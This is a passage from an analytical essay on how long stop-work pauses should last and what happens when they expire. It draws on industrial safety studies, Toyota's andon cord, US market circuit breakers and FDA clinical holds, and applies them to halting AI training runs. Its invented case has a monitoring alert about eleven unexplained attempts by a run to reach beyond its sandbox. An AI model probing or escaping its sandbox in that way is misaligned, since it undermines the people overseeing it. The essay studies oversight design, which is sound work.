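Granting the authority is easy, and many companies have done it. The RAD Group, a consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries and found that nearly all worked somewhere with a stop-work policy. But the firm's training director told Safety+Health, in *Stop-work authority*, that over 60 percent of them expected to stay silent and let the work go on if they noticed a hazard. The poll asked what people would do, which may differ from what they do, and the firm has some interest in finding this problem because it sells help with it. Even so, the wording of a question probably doesn't explain a majority that large.

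In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping an unsafe task depends on more than an individual's willingness. Some obstacles were personal, such as fear of how others would respond or doubt about one's own credibility. Others came from the workplace, such as job insecurity or a lack of support from managers and teammates. A written policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping.

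This evidence comes from workers talking in a meeting about stops. David Provan, one of Weber's co-authors, later acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that the team had never observed a stop as it happened. People asked about stopping work for safety are likely to recall the dramatic occasions and may not think of the small ones at all.

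Fear of reprisal comes up in nearly every account, and it is sometimes justified. OSHA's *Department of Labor finds New Mexico company wrongfully fired inspector* (2026) describes an inspector who used stop-work authority to halt work on a gas pipeline being installed in Watonga, Oklahoma. The inspector brought in an independent testing company to check the concerns, and the employer, Legacy Energy and Distribution, later confirmed that they were valid. Legacy then fired the inspector, alleging that the inspector had not followed the chain of command or completed a probationary period. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, ordered the company to reinstate the inspector and pay more than $35,000.

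The inspector was right about the pipeline and still lost the job. The prospect of back pay after an investigation would be little comfort to a holder deciding at 2:25 in the morning. The case came to light through a complaint, so it doesn't show how common such firings are. The union's guide lists retaliation first among the reasons for not stopping work but doesn't count cases, and it says there are few studies of US stop-work programs.

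The law may also fail to fully protect someone who uses a pause power. Safety+Health says that American workers who refuse a dangerous task of their own have protection that does not extend equally to stopping other people's work. An engineer who halts a training run is almost always stopping other people's work, so her protection would have to come mainly from the company. The refinery agreement that the United Steelworkers reprint as a model guarantees that nobody affected by a refusal loses pay, seniority or benefits, even if the hazard turns out not to have existed. That last condition matters most for AI alerts, because most of them will probably turn out to be harmless.

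The response to one shutdown can discourage operators from starting another. H2Tools' *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated* describes a high-risk facility whose written procedures let operators on duty start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. The operators had received training on this authority and said in interviews that they understood it. Even so, the control room operator did not shut the plant down when necessary, and an explosion injured people. The account attributes this failure to a lack of management support and to investigations that had undermined the shutdown process.

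An AI company could easily make the same mistake by holding a formal inquiry every time someone on night duty stops a run. It needs to find out why the alert went off, but if the inquiry also examines whether the engineer overreacted, her colleagues will learn to avoid stopping runs. Greenshields (2017) heard a similar complaint while interviewing six people with experience of safety-critical industries in Western Canada for a master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*. Formal schemes seemed counterproductive because of the bureaucracy and possible reprimand that followed a stop. An informal word to a co-worker who was standing in the wrong place appeared to work better.

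Six interviews are too few to establish how formal schemes perform in general. An informal word might persuade a colleague to fix a setting, but it wouldn't stop another team's training run on thousands of chips. The finding is more useful as a warning about what a company attaches to the formal stop.

People can also be blamed for failing to stop work. Stop-work policies often turn a permission into a duty, and the offshore rule gives workers the "responsibility and authority" to act. After an accident, an employer can ask why nobody used that authority. The United Steelworkers want contracts to forbid blaming workers this way. Without such a clause, the night engineer might be criticized for an unnecessary stop, and more harshly for a missed one, while the people who built the weak sandbox are not criticized at all.

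### Piper Alpha

Senior managers can also be reluctant to stop work. An explosion and fire at Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people on the night of July 6, 1988. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 that both kept producing after the first explosion. Claymore continued for about an hour while its manager consulted company staff on shore. Oil from the shared pipeline system helped feed the fire.

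The managers of the connected platforms could see the cost of a shutdown much more clearly than they could see what was happening on Piper Alpha. Asking someone senior was a natural response to that uncertainty, but production continued while they asked. The damage came from the default of continuing until somebody gave an instruction.

The offshore rule partly addresses this problem by requiring a single authority over joint operations, although platforms miles apart on a shared pipeline might not count as one operation. In the invented case, the sister run on the same software is in Claymore's position. The engineer has stopped the run that raised the alert, but whoever is watching the sister run may feel they have to call the research manager before stopping it. A company could avoid that by requiring the people in charge of related runs to stop them when they hear of the first stop, and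 to ask afterwards.

### Water crews who stop most days

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is the most detailed study of stops as they happen, and its findings differ greatly from those of the focus groups. During three months of fieldwork at a water utility, Havinga rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and noted every job that a crew considered not finishing, or decided not to finish, at the assigned time with its usual members.

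By that definition, crews stopped often. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. At least one job stopped on more than half the days Havinga observed. New employees swapped advice about which jobs to hand back, and nobody treated the decision as a significant event.

The crews' reasons were mostly practical. Another crew had better tools or more people, the job would outlast the shift, or it would cut off customers' water around dinner time. Many of these decisions also made the work safer, since a crew with the right equipment is less likely to get hurt, but the operators did not think of them as safety decisions.

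Procedures had little effect. Crews filled in checklists for hazardous activities, and under company policy they were supposed to stop if they could not meet a requirement. In all but one crew, operators said at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to meet. They carried on anyway, because the next crew would arrive with the same tools and face the same problem. Havinga saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Stopping helped in that case because the dispatchers could arrange for an observer.

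Several features of the utility made stopping easy. Crews told dispatchers what the job needed and did not have to convince anyone. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not suffered for it. After handing a job back, they could go on to the next one.

Where those features were missing, crews kept working if a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free. They were reluctant to leave an open hole in the street or a household without water. Operators at the most remote depot more often heard what had happened to a job they had handed back, and they talked most about the burden that a stop put on their colleagues. The night engineer's situation is closer to theirs, because she probably knows the people whose model will be late, and she will hear about the delay the next morning.

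The broad definition limits what we can conclude from the study. Handing a leaking pipe to a bigger crew is very different from halting the work of several hundred researchers, and the utility's high count includes a lot of ordinary rescheduling. Havinga said on the podcast that difficult, high-pressure stops probably exist too, and suggested that organizations could avoid many of them by arranging work so that it stays easy to stop.

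For an AI developer, that would mean giving the engineer options short of a full stop. She might cut off a run's tools while training continues on tasks that do not need them, or remove the suspicious environment from the training mix and hand it to its owner in the morning. Like a water crew, she would be choosing how the work should continue. A full stop would remain available for alerts that the smaller measures cannot contain, and deciding to use it would still be hard.

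### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly lines have the best-known version of an easy stop. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights up a signboard called an andon, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving while they work on the problem, and stops if they have not solved it by the time the car reaches a fixed position.

In many descriptions, the worker stops the line directly. In Toyota UK's *Andon*, a reader who had found both versions asked which was right. Toyota replied that both were essentially correct, since the pull alerts the leader and the line stops if the leader cannot resolve the issue in time. The leader has the rest of the worker's cycle, the short interval in which each station completes its task on a car. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) describes Toyota's reasons for waiting until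 the fixed position, which are that the wait gives the supervisor time to fix the problem and keeps the stations in step with one another if the line does halt.

This design has the same structure as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but the delay is safer in a car plant because a badly fitted seatbelt causes no harm while it moves to the next fixed position.

The cord also means the worker only has to decide whether to report a problem and ask for help. If the line stops, it is because two people could not fix the problem before the deadline, so nobody can easily accuse her of halting production on a hunch. An AI company could copy this by letting anyone raise a call on a run, which would pause automatically unless someone qualified answered and cleared it within a few minutes. That should appeal to people who are worried but unwilling to press a stop button themselves.

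Writers on manufacturing often illustrate the cord's success by comparing Toyota with Ford. The comparison comes from *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report of February 27, 2007, in which Schifferes (2007) wrote that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) quoted both numbers and the BBC's explanation, "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers." The comparison still circulates, and one retelling in 2026 dates it to 2008.

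A difference in size between the two plants could not explain a thousandfold gap. But the numbers count pulls, which are calls for help, and don't show how many pulls stopped the line. IndustryWeek's *Toyota Alters Face Of Production* reports that lines at Georgetown commonly stopped hundreds of times per shift. If the plant ran ten shifts a week, 2,000 weekly pulls would come to 200 a shift, so almost every pull would have to stop a line. That is hard to reconcile with a system meant to fix problems before the line halts. The two figures may come from different years or count different things.

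Mistrust is only one possible explanation of Ford's figure. Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) relays an account from several people, including Jeff Liker, who writes about Toyota. Ford had created a team-leader role at Dearborn so that someone would be free to answer the cord. Its finance staff then compared the plant with a sister plant without the role and found similar output and quality, so Ford dropped it. Even a worker who trusts her managers has little reason to pull the cord if nobody comes. Mark Graban, who writes the blog, cautions that almost all his Ford contacts left between 2003 and 2008, so he cannot say whether things have improved since.

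A logistics employee at Hino Motors, a truck maker in the Toyota group, described the same weakness in a 2019 review quoted in Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). The employee wrote that team leads were usually covering a station themselves and were "not really available to lead their team." This is a single anonymous review, but any AI company that gives its on-call specialists a full day's work of their own should expect similar trouble reaching them, as in the invented case, where the responder was on a plane.

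Safety manager Eric Bertolet told Safety+Health that frequent use of stop-work authority points to a larger problem in the workplace, because employers should not be providing unsafe work in the first place. He is right about formal stops for serious danger. But at Toyota a worker may pull the cord over a single badly fitted part, and a manager who tried to reduce pulls would mostly teach workers to let such parts go by. An AI company should count small calls and full stops separately, so that an effort to reduce full stops does not suppress small calls.

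### Is it the length that matters?

All this seems to support the claim that people use short, easy and quickly answered stops more than long, formal ones. Toyota's cord and the formal schemes in Greenshields' interviews fit this claim well, but the water utility fits it less well.

| Setting | How long the work waits | What a stop means for the person | How often people stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Georgetown | Seconds or minutes, if the line stops at all | A team leader comes to help | About 2,000 pulls a week, an unknown share of them stops |
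| Ford, Dearborn | Not reported | Perhaps blame, perhaps no answer | Two pulls a week |
| Water utility | Until a better-equipped crew or a better time, sometimes another day | No need to justify it; the crew takes another job | At least once on more than half of observed days |
| Formal schemes, Western Canada | Not reported | Paperwork and possible reprimand | Not counted |

A job that a water crew hands back may wait much longer than a stopped assembly line, yet crews hand jobs back all the time. The wait does them little harm, and nobody questions their judgment. This suggests that someone who holds a pause power cares less about how long work stops than about how the stop affects her and her colleagues. In most workplaces, longer stops affect them more because they are more expensive and attract more attention. A company can partly prevent this by giving idle chips to another project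 and keeping stops out of performance reviews.

None of these studies tested duration itself by comparing similar workers who had the same authority for different lengths of time. Weber, Havinga and Greenshields asked why people stop or watched them do it, and found fairly good evidence that expense to colleagues, fear of blame and a supervisor's response all matter. Toyota's stops are short, but they are also routine and blameless, and a leader answers them at once, so the pull counts don't show how much the shortness contributes.

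A very short pause might discourage people from using the power. The water crews ignored their checklists when stopping would only have passed the same problem to the next crew, and the steelworkers' guide lists the feeling that "it won't make a difference" among the reasons people keep working. If a pause ends after an hour and the specialist doesn't land until the afternoon, the engineer can predict that the run will restart with the same unexplained alert, and she may reasonably decide not to pause it. *u(T)* would then rise at first, as the pause becomes long enough to achieve something, and fall later, when the cost becomes embarrassing. The earlier discussion assumed that it only falls as the stop gets longer.

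An AI company could measure this fairly easily with a drill. It could show its on-call staff a set of old alerts, tell half of them that a stop lasts one hour and the other half that it lasts a day, and compare how many in each group stop the run. Drills would overstate everyone's willingness to stop, because stopping would not delay a real model or annoy a manager. The difference between the groups would still be better evidence about duration than anything in the industrial studies, particularly if the company ran the drill both with and without a promised response time.

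## Setting the length of the first halt

Stock exchanges make some of their halts automatic, so those halts don't depend on someone who may be reluctant to stop trading. A circuit breaker halts trading once prices have moved by a set amount, and no trader or official has to take the blame. This makes it easier to study the length of a halt separately from people's willingness to use it. US exchanges have also changed the length of their market-wide halt several times since 1988, usually with a published reason.

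### How the US halts work

The market-wide rule depends on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large companies. If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in all US stocks and stock options halts for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, so an index hovering around a 7 percent fall doesn't stop the market repeatedly.

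The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the sequence. From 9:30 a.m., a central data service receives a new index value every second and compares it with the three levels that trigger a halt. When the index crosses one, the service broadcasts a message, and the exchange that lists each stock, called its primary exchange, halts trading in it. On many exchanges, traders can keep entering and canceling orders during the halt. After 15 minutes, the primary exchange holds an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. In practice, other exchanges can't trade the stock until that auction is over.

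The 15 minutes are therefore a minimum. In March 2020, some S&P 500 stocks took up to 15 minutes more to reopen.

The two shorter halts cannot begin at or after 3:25 p.m., a cutoff that EDGA, one of the exchanges, explained in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2011). The exchanges wanted a halt to finish and stocks to reopen before 3:45, when restrictions on orders for the 4 p.m. close start. They worked backwards from the next fixed event in the day, which in the invented case would be the security specialist's afternoon landing.

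A single stock can also pause while the rest of the market trades. Under the exchanges' limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan, each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's stock averaging $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest asking price drops to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to buy or withdraw all the shares offered at that price. If they don't, the primary exchange declares a five-minute pause and then tries to reopen the stock by auction. The same process applies in reverse at the top of the band.

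The auction can fail, for example because too many sell orders have no buyer. Until 2017, other exchanges could still resume trading after ten minutes. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) approved a change that extends the pause until the primary exchange has a reopening price, unless its computers have broken down. The exchanges made this change because of problems on August 24, 2015, and expected fewer stocks to reopen and then pause again.

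Some evidence from March 2020 favors ending a halt when a condition is met rather than at a fixed minute. The Working Group found that, after that month's market-wide halts, exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks) were less likely to pause again within five or 30 minutes if their exchange could extend a reopening auction that was producing an extreme price. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of funds were on different exchanges and may have differed in other ways.

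The exchanges want much longer halts at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains their proposal for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. If a primary exchange halts a stock during those hours, the stock would stay halted for the rest of the session, which could be nearly seven hours. The exchanges argue that the market is better able to find a sensible price after 4 a.m., when more people are trading. For much the same reason, a pause that begins at 2:25 a.m. in an AI company could reasonably last longer than one that begins at 2:25 p.m.

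### From two hours to 15 minutes

The table shows how the market-wide halts changed. The early rules used the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. The table leaves out falls so large that they always ended trading for the day.

| In force from | First halt | Second halt | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 1 hour, after a 250-point fall (about 12 percent) | 2 hours, after 400 points (about 19 percent) | The crash of October 1987 |
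| July 1996 | 30 minutes, after 250 points (by then 4.5 percent) | 1 hour, after 400 points (by then 7 percent) | Better technology and greater market capacity |
| April 1998 | 1 hour, after 10 percent; shorter or no halt late in the day | 2 hours, after 20 percent; 1 hour or the rest of the day if later | The halts of October 1997, which came after too small a fall |
| 2012 pilot rules | 15 minutes, after 7 percent | 15 minutes, after 13 percent | The "flash crash" of May 2010 and faster trading |

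On October 19, 1987, the Dow lost almost 23 percent. Trade reports ran late, and the next day several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. The first circuit breakers replaced these improvised closures with planned ones. Regulators hoped that halts of an hour or two would let people learn what was happening and bring buyers back.

By 1996 the exchanges thought the first halt could be cut from an hour to half an hour. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; American Stock Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Approval* (1996) reports their argument that technology had improved, the markets could handle more orders, and people needed less time to notice a large price movement and respond to it. The SEC agreed. But no market-wide halt had happened in the eight years since the rule began, so nobody had seen how traders would use an hour-long halt.

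By October 27, 1997, the exchanges had raised the triggers for halting trading to drops of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. The Dow reached the first trigger at 2:36 p.m. that day, down 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second trigger at 3:30. The second halt was set to last an hour, but the market closed at 4:00, so trading was over for the day.

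SEC staff then interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokerage firms and three mutual fund groups, who described the 30-minute halt as "benign but of little utility" (SEC, *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997*, 1998). A few firms used it to check their orders and systems, but most waited for it to end. The reopening went smoothly, with more than 82 percent of the S&P 500 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange trading again within four minutes. Traders at one firm thought it was almost too quick, because they wanted more time with the exchange's early price indications to plan which cheap stocks to buy.

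The complaints were mostly about the triggers. The Dow had fallen by at least as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and none of the people SEC staff interviewed thought trading should have stopped so soon. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* also reported a worry that the existing breakers might spark panic selling. In April 1998 the exchanges raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 percent and restored the halts of one and two hours for falls early enough in the day. The SEC staff explained the higher triggers and the exceptions for late afternoon, but not the longer halts. Perhaps a larger, rarer fall seemed to justify a longer halt.

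The high triggers failed in a different way, by not halting trading on May 6, 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9 percent and recovered most of it within minutes. The drop fell short of the 10 percent trigger, and even a 10 percent drop would not have halted trading so late in the afternoon. The exchanges responded by lowering the triggers and cutting the halts to 15 minutes. EDGA argued that information now traveled in microseconds, so 15 minutes struck "the appropriate balance" between allowing time to assess the market and limiting the time without trading.

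EDGA presented the lower trigger and the shorter halt as a package, and the first section's formula shows why they fit together. If a 15-minute halt is as likely to solve the problem as an hour-long one, it does a quarter as much harm for the same benefit, so it is justified when the chance of real danger is a quarter of what was needed before. A shorter halt can also start later in the day, so the exchanges could move the last possible halt from 2:30 to 3:25.

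These arguments about length all rest on judgments of how fast people and machines work. When the exchanges changed the halts, they did not compare how markets behaved after halts of different lengths. The history is fairly good evidence that an hour was longer than traders needed by 1997, but it gives no reason to prefer 15 minutes over 10 or 20.

### The rush before a halt

People also respond to a halt before it happens. A trader who has borrowed money to buy shares cannot sell them during a halt, so she has a reason to sell as the price nears the level that triggers one. Her selling pushes the price closer to that level, which gives other traders the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

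*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors know that a breaker exists. As the price nears the trigger, it swings much more widely, which makes a halt more likely. Large falls also become more likely relative to large rises, and trading surges. The researchers found support for these predictions in market data.

A simpler calculation shows how strong this last step can be. Suppose that a price moves randomly, with no tendency to rise or fall. Let *d* be its distance from the trigger and *s* the standard deviation of its movement over the next hour. The chance that it touches the trigger within the hour is

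2 × Φ(−*d* / *s*),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If the price is one percentage point from the trigger and *s* is also one point, the chance is about 32 percent. If nervousness about the halt doubles *s*, the chance rises to about 62 percent, although nothing has happened to the companies.

This does not prove that circuit breakers are harmful. Chen and colleagues concluded that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading shares risk sensibly and how much is irrational speculation. That conclusion comes from an earlier version of the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) reproduced.

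The trading halts of October 1997 are a rough test of whether a longer stop causes a bigger rush to sell beforehand. The first trigger stopped trading for half an hour, and the second stopped it for the rest of the day. S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt and by 0.10 percent a minute between the two halts. Firms told the SEC staff that the prospect of the second halt strongly encouraged selling. Some selling seemed to move to the futures market, where traders could sell faster in the time left.

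The staff were more cautious than the firms. They called the evidence on the first halt mixed, partly because the Dow had come within seven points of the trigger at 1:59 and then recovered about 70 points. They thought the second trigger may have had a magnet effect, but could not separate it from the alarm already in the market. Some firms that traded by computer model had not built halts into their models and could not do so that afternoon, so they were not rushing to trade before a halt.

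China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new circuit breaker halted trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. It was triggered on two of its first four trading days, January 4 and 7, and the authorities quickly abolished it. "It was clearly not a successful experiment," Hui Chen told MIT Sloan. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the halts failed to steady prices, slowed their adjustment, and increased volatility and speculation.

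China's two triggers were close to the ones US regulators had rejected 18 years earlier, which halted trading at falls of about 4.5 and 7 percent. In both cases, trading resumed after a short halt with the market only two or three percentage points from a much longer one, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do it immediately. Under today's US rule, the market has to fall another 13 percentage points after the first halt before trading ends for the day.

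The length of the first halt may affect the rush to act before a stop less than what comes soon after it. In an AI company, nobody has time to rush when an alert stops a run without warning. The pressure would build later, if everyone knew that a three-hour pause would become a two-week one at noon. At 11:45, a research manager would push hard for somebody to declare the alert harmless, or start as many other jobs as possible before the longer stop reached them.

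*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, proposes triggering halts based on how volatile prices are instead of how far they have fallen. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect. The AI equivalent would be to extend a pause based on what investigators have found, so that no one is rushing to beat a known deadline.

### Four halts in March 2020

The 15-minute rule went unused for almost eight years, then stopped the market four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread. All four were first-level halts. The falls in the table are measured from the previous day's close.

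| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0 percent down | 7.6 percent down |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6 percent down | 9.5 percent down |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2 percent down | 12 percent down |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8 percent down | 5.2 percent down |

On all four days the index went lower after the halt than before it. The breaker's designers wanted prices to move in an orderly way and never meant to stop them from reaching a new level, so by their standard the further falls were not a failure.

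The Working Group judged that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The second-to-second price swings seen before the halts soon eased, but for the market as a whole they eased only to the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks. The group likened the result to the calm of January 2020, but its own data support that comparison mainly for exchange-traded funds. Prices might also have settled without a halt, since the opening minutes of a bad day are often the most volatile.

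*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* handles that problem better. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change after an event with the change in a group the event did not affect. Immediately after the market reopened, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Trading volume also rose, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped on balance. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, reported a more favorable result in 2022, with selling pressure easing and prices becoming more informative after trading resumed.

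Both findings can be true if trading is unsettled in the first minutes after a halt but the market benefits later. Neither study can show that 15 minutes is the best length, because all four halts had the same length.

The Working Group endorsed 15 minutes without testing it either. In October 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had adopted an earlier industry task force's recommendation to restart trading in stock index futures (contracts on the future level of an index) after ten minutes. This gives stock traders five minutes of fresh prices before their own market reopens. The Working Group preferred not to change the length of the halt at the same time. That caution is sensible, but the right length remains as unsettled as it was in 2012.

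Restarting futures trading early is a useful idea because it resumes a small, informative part of the activity while the rest stays stopped, much as OpenAI ran smaller training jobs before its largest one.

The group also rejected the claim that the 7 percent trigger acts as a magnet, drawing prices toward it. The index fell 6.07 percent on March 11 without reaching 7, and 12.18 percent on March 16 without reaching 13. These two near misses are weak evidence against the claim, because a magnet effect would only make reaching a trigger more likely. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, which left traders hardly any time to rush to sell before the halt.

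### How an investigation differs from a market

A market halt can be short because thousands of traders work out what the shares are worth at the same time. Each reads the news and enters an order, and the auction combines the orders. Nobody has to discover why prices fell. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) treat circuit breakers as a tool against runs, in which people sell because they expect others to sell. A pause may be enough to interrupt that fear.

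Someone has to find a fault in a sandbox, because a pause of any length won't end it, and the search may take ten minutes or two weeks. Even in finance, halts are longer when officials suspect a problem at a particular company. The SEC can suspend trading in that company's shares for up to ten days. An AI company that copied the 15-minute trading halt would be using a length suited to a different task.

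A market-wide halt also differs from a stopped AI run because it applies to every trader at once, so nobody loses ground to a competitor who keeps trading. An AI company that stops a run has no such protection. Even exchanges struggle to stop all trading at once. In March 2020 the Chicago exchange halted its futures by hand, about a minute after each trigger, and around 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps. In the invented case, the sister run on the same software has been going for more than five hours.

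The exchanges' approach to the first halt does carry over. They consider how long people need to learn what has happened and reopen in an orderly way, not how long the whole recovery will take. For a training run, the first pause would have to be long enough to reach someone who can read the logs, let them form an initial view, and either restart the run safely or hand the question on. After the night-time alert, reaching the specialist takes until the afternoon, which is probably most of the time needed. An hour's pause would be like the 1997 halt, when most of the staff sat and waited.

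Preparation can shorten that period. As the market neared each of the March 2020 triggers, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and regulators, so the people who had to coordinate were already talking when trading stopped. The industry also rehearses halts four times a year. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The Working Group thought this was partly because of practice from the first three and partly because all the stocks had already been trading that day. An AI company that has never rehearsed a stop should allow more time for its first one.

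## Deciding what happens when the time runs out

A well-chosen first period can still end without a decision. Suppose the invented company had let the engineer's pause stand until 4 p.m., to allow for the security specialist's flight, and the flight was three hours late. At 4 p.m. nobody would know more about the alert than the engineer did at 2:25 a.m. The default at expiry would then determine whether the run restarts, stays stopped until someone clears it, or ends for good.

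Each default puts pressure on different people.

| Default at expiry | Holder | Team whose work stopped | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work restarts | Must find the danger before the deadline | Gains if the investigation is slow | Has to act to keep the work stopped |
| Work stays stopped | Has time to investigate, and little reason to admit a false alarm quickly | Has to produce evidence that the problem is fixed | Can put off a hard decision |
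| Project ends | May hesitate to stop work that colleagues could lose | Has to settle the problem in time, or is tempted to hide it | Can kill the project by doing nothing |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, uses all three defaults at different stages. Its experience gives some idea of how long stopped work waits under each and how the people involved respond.

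### Two meanings of silence

Before testing an unapproved drug on people in the United States, the trial's sponsor, usually a company or a researcher, sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin. The agency objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way.

After a hold, silence from the FDA has the opposite effect. Under the rules in the eCFR, a held trial can resume only when the FDA notifies the sponsor that it may. Once the sponsor has sent a complete response to the problems in the order, the agency has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or explain why it is maintaining it. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped. Congress created this duty to reply in a 1997 law, according to the Federal Register (1998).

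The two defaults make sense together because an official's silence is evidence of different things in each case. Most new applications have nothing seriously wrong with them, so one that draws no objection is probably sound. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug center received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them, about 9 percent, on hold within 30 days. Once an official has identified a problem, further silence doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. An AI company could apply the same logic by letting routine changes to a run go ahead unless someone objects, but requiring an explicit decision to restart a run that someone has stopped.

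The comparison is limited because the people who can impose FDA holds are much more senior than the night engineer. FDA staff instructions reserve the power to impose, keep or lift a hold to division directors, who cannot delegate it. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency must first try to resolve the matter with the sponsor. A clinical hold is therefore closer to the considered decision that ought to follow the engineer's pause than to the pause itself. An open-ended stop is easier to justify when it rests on a director's judgment than when it rests on one person's reading of an alert.

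In another respect, the FDA's rule would suit the engineer well because, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, it doesn't require proof of danger. The agency can put a trial on hold just because the application lacks the information needed to assess the risk.

The hold order must identify the trials it covers and briefly explain the reason, and a fuller written explanation must follow within 30 days. The sponsor can then restart by correcting the problems the FDA has cited or by showing in some other way that the trial can proceed. The second route would help resolve the disagreement in the invented case, where the manager wants a quiet log and the engineer wants a known cause. If the company cut the run's connection to the outside network, it might restart safely before anyone had explained the eleven attempts.

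A written list of problems also protects the team from a reviewer who keeps adding conditions. But the 30-day clock starts only when the sponsor's response is complete, so an overworked official could gain time by finding a gap in the response. An AI company would need to decide who judges whether a response is complete. It could also ask for the written reason much sooner than the FDA does, because the engineer already knows why she stopped the run, even if the reason is only that she cannot explain an alert.

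### Holding a trial to gain time

If a trial can start unless a reviewer objects, a reviewer who hasn't finished by the last day must either let it begin with a question unanswered or object mainly to get more time.

Two members of Congress, Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, suspected the FDA's biologics center of using holds to get more time. In a letter published by Rep. Guthrie's office (2023), they wrote that the center should not use holds "as a means for FDA to gain additional time." Researchers and patients had told them about holds on cell and gene therapies over issues that a conversation might have settled. Across the agency, holds averaged 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years.

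The letter also cites press reports that requests to run trials rose 43 percent between 2014 and 2021, while holds rose 66 percent. The extra holds could come from officials who are short of time or from the growing share of cell and gene therapies, which are newer and harder to assess. An agency spokesperson gave roughly the second explanation, but the totals aren't enough to tell the two apart.

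Even if some officials do hold trials to gain time, this is not obviously wrong, because the alternative is to give people a drug whose risks nobody has finished checking. The complaint is about the length of the delay, since patients with fatal diseases may lose months because a reviewer needed another week. A company that wants its reviewers to object honestly has to make sure a small objection causes only a short delay.

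Sponsors also adapt to the threat of a hold. According to FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), sponsors who fear holds and don't know what the agency needs "routinely over-submit data", which causes delays. The agency plans to clarify its requirements and to test having outside research institutions advise sponsors as they prepare their applications. An AI development team that fears a pause may likewise submit too many test results, leaving the reviewer less time for the few that matter.

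### How long held trials wait

The 125 applications that the drug center held in 2013 are the best evidence on duration because they cover a whole year of first-time applications, including those that sponsors never announced. Within a year of the hold, 64 had become active. Their median wait was 111 days, and waits ranged from 32 to 341 days.

That median understates how long holds usually last, because it leaves out every application that did not become active within the year. The median of all 125 is the 63rd to come off hold, which was the second slowest of the 64 that became active in that time. The typical wait was therefore probably most of a year. The two-week figure for OpenAI's summer pause has the same bias.

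The sponsors' work seems to account for most of the waiting. If the FDA answered only one complete response, and did so within its 30 days, a sponsor with a 111-day hold took at least 81 days to prepare that response. A faster reviewer could have saved a month at most. Similarly, a strict deadline for an AI company's reviewer will do little to shorten a pause if the repair takes three weeks.

The reasons for the holds varied, and many applications had several.

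| Type of problem | Held applications affected, out of 125 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 67 | No clear rule for when to stop giving a patient the drug |
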